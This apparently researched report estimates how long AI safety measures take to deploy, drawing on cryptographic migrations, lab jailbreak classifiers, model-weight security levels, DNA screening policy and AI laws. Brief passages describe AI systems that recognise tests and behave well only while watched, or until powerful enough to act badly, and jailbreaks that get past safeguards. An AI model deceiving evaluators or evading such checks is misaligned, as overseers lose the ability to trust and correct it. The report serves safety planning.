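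CIRG and the NSA also recommend crypto-agility, the ability to replace one cryptographic algorithm with another quickly and without rebuilding the system around it. Hurst wants organisations to be able to change algorithms again without an outage. To do that, they need to know where they use each algorithm, and their equipment needs enough spare memory and processing power for a more demanding one.

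Crypto-agility, which means building systems so that their cryptographic algorithms can be replaced quickly, shortens the next migration. Suppose an organisation takes ten years to adopt a new signature algorithm, and researchers then find a flaw that attackers will be able to use in three years. If the second change also takes ten years, the organisation will be exposed for seven. If its systems allow it to swap algorithms in two years, it will finish a year before attackers can use the flaw. Crypto-agility does not protect encrypted records that an attacker has already copied.

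Flexibility also has risks, because a system that supports several codes may let an attacker force it to use the weakest, as some servers that still permitted SHA-1 did. Its owners must therefore be able to switch old codes off, and they need a tested alternative. SLH-DSA is one for signatures, because its security depends on hash functions rather than lattices. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. NIST is also examining more signature schemes. It advanced 14 of 40 proposals to a second round in October 2024, but LaMacchia and colleagues expected the selection to take at least another two years. CIRG wants standards bodies to prioritise such alternatives even if they are less efficient.

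Some equipment will never be able to switch to quantum-safe cryptography. Many devices check software updates against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware. The NSA warns that owners may find this key difficult or impossible to replace after purchase, and tells them to plan for new hardware where necessary. An industrial controller bought in 2026 with an elliptic-curve key in its chip and a 15-year working life would rely on that key until 2041.

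## Why were some migrations slow, and do the same causes apply to AI?

A migration has five stages. People accept that the threat is real, agree on a replacement, build it into products, deploy the products, and then deal with the old systems that remain. The first stage ends when someone with the power to make the change commits to it, which can be years after experts recognise the danger. Building and deploying overlap, so the table gives one period for both.

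| Migration | Accepting the threat | Agreeing a replacement | Building and deploying | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 in website certificates | 2005 to 2013 | SHA-2 already existed | 2013 to 2017 | Other uses, until the end of 2030 or later |
| 1024-bit RSA in website certificates | 2005 to 2011 | Longer keys already existed | 2011 to 2013 | Email and old devices, still going in 2026 |
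| Post-quantum cryptography | 1994 to 2015 | 2015 to 2024 | 2024 to 2035, as planned | Some equipment, perhaps until 2041 |

The long tail is the longest stage for SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA, at 13 years or more each. Acceptance is the second longest, at about eight years for SHA-1 and six for 1024-bit RSA. For post-quantum cryptography, acceptance took 21 years, although there was little reason to hurry while quantum computers were tiny laboratory experiments.

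Migration time, y, excludes the years it takes to accept that the threat is real, but organisations accept this at different times. A hospital may still doubt the threat when its software supplier has a fix ready to install.

### Why installation takes years

Designing and programming a replacement often takes less time than deploying it. *On PQC Migration and Crypto-Agility* (2021) notes that vendors and administrators took far longer to update their products than programmers took to write SHA-256, the most common member of the SHA-2 family. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) adds that the change was slow even though SHA-1 and SHA-256 do the same job in the same way and differ mainly in output length. Programmers usually write the choice of algorithm directly into each application. *Intent-Based Cryptographic API Design for Cryptographic Agility*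 (2026) explains that somebody then has to find every affected application, change it, test it and reinstall it.

Migrations can also be slow because systems depend on one another. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) represents a migration as a network of components, with an arrow from each component to any other that has to change before it or at the same time. A payroll program, for example, cannot adopt a new code before the software library it relies on. If the program and a bank's server each need the other to use the same code, they have to change together. The paper proves that large projects can be expected to have so many of these dependencies that teams cannot do most of the work in parallel. But if both sides can run the old and new codes for a while, either can change first. Browsers and servers adopted post-quantum key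 exchange this way.

Equipment adds further delay. *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Campbell, 2025) estimates that replacing the tamper-resistant devices in which banks store their keys can take two to three years, including 12 to 24 months for security certification. Smart meters and medical implants may stay in use for 10 to 20 years. Old network equipment can discard messages that are longer than it was designed to handle. *The transition to post-quantum cryptography, metaphorically* (Gazdag and Grundner-Culemann) defends engineers who hesitate because they have seen such failures before.

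Finally, the people who do the work often gain little from it. Campbell points out that dropping an old algorithm costs its users money and brings them no immediate benefit. Shorter certificate lifetimes, for example, limit the damage from a stolen key, but according to Unmitigated Risk's *How Organizational Inertia Externalizes Risk in the WebPKI* (2025), certificate authorities resisted a 398-day limit until Apple announced in 2020 that its browser would reject anything longer. The post is a practitioner's polemic, but the sequence matches what happened with SHA-1.

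### MD5 and the Flame malware

MD5, a hash function that many systems used before and alongside SHA-1, dates from 1991. Cryptographers found weaknesses in its design in 1993 and full collisions in 2004. SHA-1 had been available as a replacement since 1995, but Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (*MD5 considered harmful today*, 2008) still found six certificate authorities that signed with MD5. They bought a certificate from one of the six, RapidSSL, and used it with an MD5 collision to gain the ability to issue certificates for any website.

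In a mailing-list post about the attack, *MD5 considered harmful today*, Finney (2008) notes that about 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team collected used MD5, and that RapidSSL had issued 97% of those. RapidSSL's owner, Verisign, stopped using MD5 for these certificates on the day of the announcement. One company was therefore responsible for nearly all of the exposure in the sample, and it stopped adding to that exposure within hours of the failure becoming public.

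Microsoft did not make the same change in a less visible service, which licensed remote-desktop software. The service automatically issued certificates to business customers and still signed them with MD5. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spyware that posed as genuine Microsoft software. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how the attackers did it. Recent versions of Windows would have rejected a licensing certificate as proof of who wrote a program, because it contained a field marked as critical that Windows did not recognise. The attackers predicted the serial number and dates of the next certificate, made a forgery without the critical field but with the same MD5 hash, and copied Microsoft's signature onto it.

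The forged certificate was dated February 2010, more than five years after the first MD5 collision. The Dutch institute CWI found that Flame's makers had used a previously unknown version of the attack, which they may have been developing before June 2009. Microsoft released an emergency update on 3 June 2012, six days after a public report on the malware. Microsoft replaced the licensing certificates with new ones signed using SHA-1, which NIST had told federal agencies six years earlier to stop using for signatures.

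### RC4, old TLS, Heartbleed and the year 2000

In 2001 researchers broke the way early Wi-Fi networks used the RC4 cipher, but websites kept using it, and some even switched to it in 2011 to avoid an attack on other ciphers. A practical weakness in its use on the web became public in 2013. In September 2015 Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop RC4 early the next year. Chrome and Firefox did so in January 2016, and Microsoft's browsers followed in August. All of them had dropped RC4 within a year of the announcement, but about 15 years after the Wi-Fi attack.

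The same companies and Apple announced in October 2018 that they would remove the first two versions of TLS in early 2020. A better version had existed since 2008, and only around 1% of connections still used the old ones. Even so, the removal took longer than planned. Mozilla removed them from Firefox in March 2020, then restored them because some government websites with information about Covid-19 still needed them. Firefox and Chrome completed the change that summer.

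Heartbleed was a programming error in OpenSSL, software that many secure websites use. It let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, which could include private keys. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, together with a fix. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were vulnerable at first. Two days after the disclosure, they found the flaw on 11% of the secure sites among the million most popular, and after two months on about 3%. Site owners were much slower to replace certificates whose keys might have leaked, and only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites did so in the first month. Until they did, a thief with the old key could still impersonate them, even after they had fixed the software.

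The year-2000 problem came from programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and so would mistake 2000 for 1900. The US Social Security Administration began repairing its programs in 1989, but many organisations waited until the late 1990s. In 1997 only about a fifth of the US government's most important systems were ready, but by December 1999 nearly all were. No single company could install the repairs for everyone, and they probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. Some countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, so part of the spending may have been unnecessary. Programmers also saved time by treating two-digit years from 00 to, say, 19 as 2000 to 2019, which only postponed the problem.

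### What the fast cases shared

| Change | Few gatekeepers | Firm deadline | Automatic updates | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RapidSSL drops MD5 | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Browsers drop RC4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In researchers' demonstrations |
| Browsers drop old TLS | Yes | Yes, with a short delay | Yes | No |
| Heartbleed patch | One supplier, many operators | No | On some servers | Yes |
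| Year-2000 repair | No | Yes, immovable | Rarely | Expected on a known date |

None of these four features was present in every case, so none is essential. The year-2000 repair succeeded without gatekeepers or automatic updates because everyone knew the date and nobody could postpone it. Even so, many organizations started late and paid heavily to finish on time.

Another feature of the fast cases is that the people who had to do the work would soon suffer if they didn't. A company with unrepaired software risked being unable to pay its staff in January 2000. A website that still depended on RC4 in 2016 would lose visitors. By contrast, the owner of a SHA-1 certificate in 2010 lost nothing by waiting, because an attack would have harmed visitors, and browsers did not warn them. The browser makers' deadlines shifted some of the consequences of waiting to the owner.

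This also explains why operators patched servers against Heartbleed faster than they replaced certificates whose keys might have leaked. An unpatched server was obviously open to attack, while those certificates kept working normally.

### Problems without a known solution

The first objection to using these cases as a guide to AI is that cryptographers usually had a replacement to install. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system much more capable than people reliably does what they intend, so y has no definite length for that problem.

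Post-quantum cryptography also began without a replacement, but cryptographers knew they could test a candidate by publishing it and inviting everyone to attack it. This did not always work quickly, as SIKE's late failure showed, but it gave researchers an agreed way to reject bad designs. A test of an AI system is harder to interpret if the system can recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

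In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", though they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system with bad judgement would fail early. This is a good defence against systems that are careless or take instructions too literally, but a much weaker one against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to get away with behaving badly, which is the case that worries people who expect superintelligence.

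For misuse, they argue that the main defences should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the request does not include the criminal's plan. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training already exist, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. If this is right, many measures against misuse have a known replacement or at least an improvement, and the objection applies mainly to loss of control.

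The timing rule can still help with an unsolved problem by setting a deadline for the research. Suppose a dangerous frontier model is five years away and a new safety technique would take two years to build into models and deploy. Researchers then have three years to find it. The cryptographic record offers evidence about the two-year estimate, but not about whether three years of research will be enough.

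### Central control of frontier models

The second objection, by contrast, is that y could be days or weeks instead of years. A few companies run most frontier models on their own servers. If one of them improves a filter or retrains a model, the change can reach every customer without anyone installing anything. This process is even more centralised than a browser update.

For measures inside hosted models, this objection is largely correct, and RapidSSL's switch from MD5 is a better precedent than the slow retreat from SHA-1. Some delays remain, because companies have to test that a new safeguard does not block legitimate work, and they often keep older versions running for customers who have built products on them. A company that can add a safeguard in an afternoon can also remove it just as quickly.

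Deploying a safeguard quickly also matters less if the safeguard is weak or attackers can use another model. Kapoor and Narayanan consider training models to refuse misuse "extremely brittle", and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A developer cannot update a copy that a criminal has downloaded, and the criminal has good reason not to install the update. Central control therefore lets a developer deploy a safeguard very quickly, but the safeguard may protect people from outsiders only until an open-weight model catches up.

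### Using AI to do the work

AI may also speed up the migration. Chugani (2026) argues in *AI-Accelerated Quantum Cryptography* that AI is bringing the quantum threat closer while making large post-quantum migrations manageable. Coding agents are well suited to the slow job of finding and changing algorithms across thousands of source files. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about defence in general. They cite Google, which added language models to the automated tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software.

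How much AI speeds up a migration depends on how much of the delay comes from writing code. Take a ten-year migration with three years of finding and changing software and seven years of testing it on live equipment, certifying devices and waiting for suppliers. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls to 7.3 years. If AI also brings the threat forward from nine years away to six, the organisation would finish 1.3 years late, compared with one year late without AI.

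AI could also shorten parts of the other seven years, for example by writing tests or working out the order in which connected systems should change. It cannot easily speed up changes at a factory that shuts down for maintenance once a year, or approval from a regulator who requires months of trials. Similarly, in the first months of Mythos, defenders found software flaws faster but did not repair them any faster. For software that updates itself, the code is most of the work, so AI could greatly shorten y.

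### A sample of famous delays

People who write about cryptographic migrations usually want others to start one, so they tend to choose slow examples and rarely mention quick emergency fixes. *Identifying Research Challenges in Post Quantum Cryptography Migration and Cryptographic Agility* (Ott and Peikert, 2019) reports that past migrations took "a decade or more".

As with SHA-1, the estimates also depend on which start and end dates each writer chooses. Ott and Peikert's examples include the move from Triple DES, an older symmetric cipher, to AES. Campbell estimates that the adoption of AES took about five years, from 2001 to 2006, and Loebenberger and colleagues call the change from DES to AES an exception to the usual slowness. But NIST allowed federal agencies to encrypt with Triple DES until the end of 2023, so someone who counts until then could put the migration at 22 years.

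The evidence is also biased in the other direction, toward fast migrations. Researchers measure public websites because they can scan them, and websites are among the easiest systems to change. Nobody was counting MD5 signatures in Microsoft's licensing service before Flame. The slowest migrations may also be missing from averages because they haven't finished. Loebenberger and colleagues mention the move to IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, which has taken more than 20 years, partly because engineers found ways to keep using the old one.

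An average of these cases would therefore mean little. It is better to compare the AI measure with past migrations that share its main features, such as the number of organisations that must act and whether anyone can force them to. With so few cases, this comparison can show whether a measure is likely to take months or decades, but it can't reliably distinguish six years from nine.

### Who pays and who benefits

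Commercial incentives are the fifth difference. Browser makers had little to lose by rejecting SHA-1, especially when they all did it at about the same time, and they benefited from a web that people trusted. An AI developer that restricts its best model may lose customers to a rival. It may also be selling the capability that creates the danger, which was never true of the browser makers.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that the market sometimes rewards safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after moving more aggressively, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety partly explains these outcomes. Social media companies faced less pressure, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation system harmed someone than that a car did. Training models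 to behave well has also helped developers sell them, since businesses don't want a chatbot that insults their customers.

The sample is only a handful of car companies, but the contrast suggests when incentives will help. A developer will fix a model that deletes a customer's files, because the customer knows whom to blame. If a criminal uses the same model to help plan an attack on a hospital, the victims may never learn which model it was, and they were probably not the developer's customers. Adopting measures against such harms resembles replacing SHA-1 before 2013, when the people who could act were not the ones harmed by the delay. A regulator, an insurer or a large buyer will likely need to set a deadline for these measures.

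### Slow institutions and fast attackers

Kapoor and Narayanan also question whether slow institutions hinder only defenders. They argue that AI affects society mainly when organisations adopt it, which happens slowly. Factories needed nearly 40 years after the first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society.

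The argument works well for harms that depend on adoption. An AI system cannot make bad decisions about patients across a country until hospitals have bought it, connected it to their records and given it authority. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases after doing well in its developer's tests. The time it took to spread gave hospitals a chance to notice the problem. For such harms, the same institutional delays that lengthen y also push back z, so a slow safety measure may still be in time.

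Attackers don't have to wait for this process, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A criminal who downloads a new hacking tool needs no purchasing committee, staff training or approval from a regulator. To address misuse, they therefore rely on strengthening society's defences instead.

Some attackers face delays of their own. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice from a model, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But an AI developer can use a new model inside the company as soon as training ends, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives no protection if that model is dangerous.

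### Which AI measures resemble a cryptographic migration

The closest matches are measures that many independent organisations must install on old equipment.

| AI safety measure | Who has to act | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| New safeguard in a hosted model | One developer | RapidSSL's switch from MD5 |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Suppliers in many countries | Certificate authorities, which changed when browser makers enforced a rule |
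| Software patches for ordinary phones and browsers | A few suppliers with automatic updates | Browsers' removal of RC4 |
| Protection of hospitals and utilities against AI-assisted hacking | Thousands of operators with old equipment | The long tails of SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA |
| Reliable control of systems more capable than people | Researchers first, then developers | The search for post-quantum codes, but without an agreed test |
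| Recall of an open-weight model | Everyone who has a copy, including attackers | None |

The last row has no precedent because recalling a model would require the cooperation of the people the recall is meant to stop, whereas a cryptographic migration protects people who want the new code, or at least do not object to it.

Many measures combine a fast part with a slow one. An AI company might find a flaw in a pump controller on Monday, and the manufacturer might release a fix on Friday. That part would be fast, like the response to Heartbleed. But if a utility that uses the controller can install the fix only during its annual shutdown, it stays exposed until then, and y is the time until the shutdown. If the controller cannot accept updates at all, y is the time until the utility replaces it.

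## How long do AI safety measures take to put in place?

Anthropic and OpenAI each began using stronger safeguards against weapons misuse less than two years after promising them. The United States will have taken 17 years to turn its advice on screening DNA orders into a rule, and the rule covers only part of the market. Most other AI safety measures with a dated record fall between these. Some important measures, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign government, have no dated record, so the only estimates are forecasts by the people working on them.

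The simplest way to measure y, the migration time, is to count from a public event, such as a published commitment or a new bill, to the day the measure takes effect. This count can start too early, because a company may publish a commitment long before anyone starts building the measure, and it can end too early, because a measure can take effect before anyone has shown that it works.

### Safeguards inside a laboratory

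Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 18 September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). In these documents, both companies set capability thresholds and promised stronger protections for any model that reached them. OpenAI set its thresholds high, and the revised version of its *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

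Anthropic first used its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 and announced them on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). OpenAI activated its equivalent that July for ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. Putting these protections in place took Anthropic 20 months and OpenAI 19.

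Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the main safeguard, a set of classifier models that check each request and each response in real time and block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get a model to give detailed answers to many dangerous questions, but not to stop someone from learning a single textbook fact. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. When one turns up, the company's engineers generate similar examples and train a new classifier on them, so repairing the safeguard takes much less time than building the first version.

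OpenAI uses similar safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), its model refuses requests that might be meant to help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems flag suspicious requests for expert review.

Both companies activated the protections as a precaution, without being sure that their models needed them. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The activation dates therefore reflect when the companies released these models as well as how long the engineering took. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began the work while its best model still did not require ASL-3. With an urgent deadline, a company might have finished in under 20 months. Now that the classifiers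 exist, a company can also fit them to a new model before release.

These safeguards matter more than earlier ones did. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on the safeguards for the first time. Evidence that such safeguards work was still limited when the companies activated them. Anthropic's tests before release suggested that the classifiers substantially reduced successful jailbreaks, but the company expected people to find new ones. Anthropic also gives some users access to models without these blocks, so the protection depends partly on choosing those users well.

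ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A two-terabyte model would take about six hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It designed ASL-3 to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, and planned further work on defending against disloyal employees.

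### Protecting model weights from states

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their answers to define five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. These levels are separate from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, despite the similar names.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
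|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and access records |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
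| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except when serving customers; eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that parts of it might take years.

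In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, gave a rough estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were well behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). This was her personal impression, since the companies do not publish their levels. Her group wanted US laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years, but she thought the work should take one or two years and had started about three years late.

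The group published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets the target at 2028 or 2029, three to five years after the group's founding in March 2025. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, also thinks the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems against states. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a government programme to coordinate the work. The version on the website of its publisher, IFP, schedules it over two to three years. These estimates come from people who want governments and companies to start the work, and nobody has completed such a project, so they are unconfirmed.

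The SL5 target also divides y into preparation and activation. Thiergart and colleagues want a laboratory to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, which is possible only if preparation is already complete. If preparation takes three years, a laboratory that starts in January 2026 can choose to activate SL5 in January 2029 and have it by July 2029. A laboratory that starts preparing in January 2029 will not have it until July 2032.

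Most of the preparation involves buildings and hardware. The draft standard requires the weights to be kept in shielded facilities with no connection to outside networks. Large amounts of data must be moved between sites on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several data centres. The AI chips must protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current chips don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the host computer's processor for part of this protection. Chip makers need years to add such features, so laboratories have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

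Some parts have no known solution. Training data from outside may contain hidden attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to detect attacks by a sophisticated adversary. They also do not know whether companies can vet their own staff well enough without the government's help. As with the search for post-quantum codes, a target date for this research is a poor guide to when it will succeed.

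Protecting the weights would still leave the ideas behind them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a person can pass on some valuable techniques in a short conversation. A state that learned enough of them might build an equivalent model without stealing any weights.

### Screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and mails it. Screening an order means checking it against known dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Someone can get advice about a pathogen from an AI model but still has to obtain the physical material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) therefore describes DNA synthesis as the main point at which others can intervene.

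The danger was clear long before modern AI. In 2002 researchers made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company name and had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The later steps appear in Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, and in more recent accounts:

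| Date | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | A federal advisory board recommends that researchers with federal funding use only suppliers that screen |
| October 2010 | The government publishes voluntary guidance for suppliers |
| April 2024 | A new framework makes screening a condition of federal research funding, starting in April 2025 |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a revision or replacement within 90 days |
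| November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement is due to take full effect |

The 2010 guidance was the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. A binding rule will have taken 17 years from that guidance and nearly 21 from the advisory board's recommendation. The officials who wrote the guidance chose a voluntary approach because they could update it easily and would not need to create a regulator.

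Many DNA suppliers began screening orders before the law required it. One of the first, Blue Heron, was testing screening software soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, and five companies agreed on a common protocol in 2009. By 2024 large suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Screening costs money, particularly when an expert has to examine a suspicious match, so suppliers that skipped it could undercut their competitors. The falling price of DNA also left less revenue to pay for screening.

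The 2024 framework would have solved part of this problem sooner. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that screening under the framework was due to start on 26 April 2025 for sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and on 13 October 2026 for sequences of 50 or more. President Trump signed his order nine days after the first date. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page, then told visitors to wait for a new framework. The new framework came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and delayed the start of screening at 50 nucleotides by a year.

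The new policy is stronger in several ways. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will test the screening software and the suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, may run only jobs that approved software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

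But the policy binds only people who receive federal money for life sciences research, and about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no such funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall also worries about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the rule for new machines does not cover. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the old machines but don't have to. NIST's part depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

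Only legislation can cover the other buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) went to a committee in January, and NTI reports that it and a House bill were still pending in November. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in its next session and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that optimistic schedule, all US suppliers would have to screen from about 2028, 18 years after the first guidance. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Union expects to adopt its proposed mandate in 2027.

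A legal duty to screen does not guarantee that screening catches dangerous orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by staff of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets separate 2030 goals for how many suppliers screen (more than 80%) and how many identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (90%). Even then, an attacker would need to find only one careless supplier, so Monrad, Janika and Tessa also want policies that make it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

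### Fixing software in critical infrastructure

For known software flaws, the time to put a fix in place is measured from when the supplier releases it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already use. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them, and about 8% were still unfixed after a year. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for a newly listed flaw within five days. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security company Bitsight, found a much longer median of 174 days. Bitsight scans organisations from outside, whether or not they keep track of their own flaws, so its sample probably includes more neglected systems.

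These are observed times, but mainly for ordinary business computers. Hospitals and utilities with old equipment are likely to be slower. The slowest cases matter most because attackers can choose their targets. RAND gives the example of SamSam, malicious software that attackers used to extort money between 2015 and 2018 by exploiting flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012.

Giving defenders early access to a strong model takes almost no time. Project Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic announced it, but Aspen Digital found that repairs did not get faster.

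A large increase in the number of fixes can even make y longer. Suppose a water utility can install 20 fixes during each quarterly shutdown, and its suppliers release 15 a quarter. The utility keeps up, and no fix waits much more than three months. If AI helps the suppliers find more flaws and they release 30 fixes a quarter, the backlog grows by 10 each quarter. After two years, 80 fixes are waiting, and if the utility installs them in order, a new one waits a year to be installed. Early access helps the utility only if it also gets more staff, more frequent shutdowns or a way to decide which fixes it can safely skip.

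### AI laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its main duties start at different times:

| Part of the Act | Start date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | 3.8 years |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 years |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 6.6 years |
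| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 7.3 years |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them by 16 and 12 months. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from December 2026, just over four months after it came into force. Companies can comply with that ban by withdrawing the apps, which doesn't require a detailed technical standard.

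The 2021 proposal also contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, as such models became prominent. Those duties took over four years to put in place, counting from the proposal, but most of that time was spent on a law with a different focus.

American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its sponsor had introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that earlier bill, California took almost two years. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, takes effect 22 months later, in January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, and most of it also takes effect in January 2027.

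These laws are quicker partly because they require less. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York also requires frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Several of the largest developers already had such frameworks, so they could comply without inventing new safeguards. A published framework describes what a company intends to do, but someone still has to check that the company does it. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which don't start until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

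Official start dates are therefore uncertain estimates of y until the dates arrive. The European high-risk duties and DNA screening at 50 nucleotides were both delayed by at least a year. A planner who depends on a future legal deadline should allow for a similar delay.

### International rules and verification

Countries agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. They took 13 years, until November 2026, to agree to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Even if the experts finish on time, the text will be ready 15 years after countries first agreed to discuss the weapons. If the text is a treaty, countries would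 then need to ratify it, which often takes several more years.

Autonomous weapons may be an unusually hard case, because military powers want to use them and the talks require consensus. Governments can move faster when the leading powers agree. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their medium-range missiles, and inspectors started work in July 1988. But the two countries had been negotiating, with interruptions, since 1981, and the inspectors were counting large objects at known sites.

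Checking an agreement about AI would be harder. If a country promised not to train models above a certain size, for example, other countries would need to know what its data centres were computing without seeing its secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that the approaches could eventually work together, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

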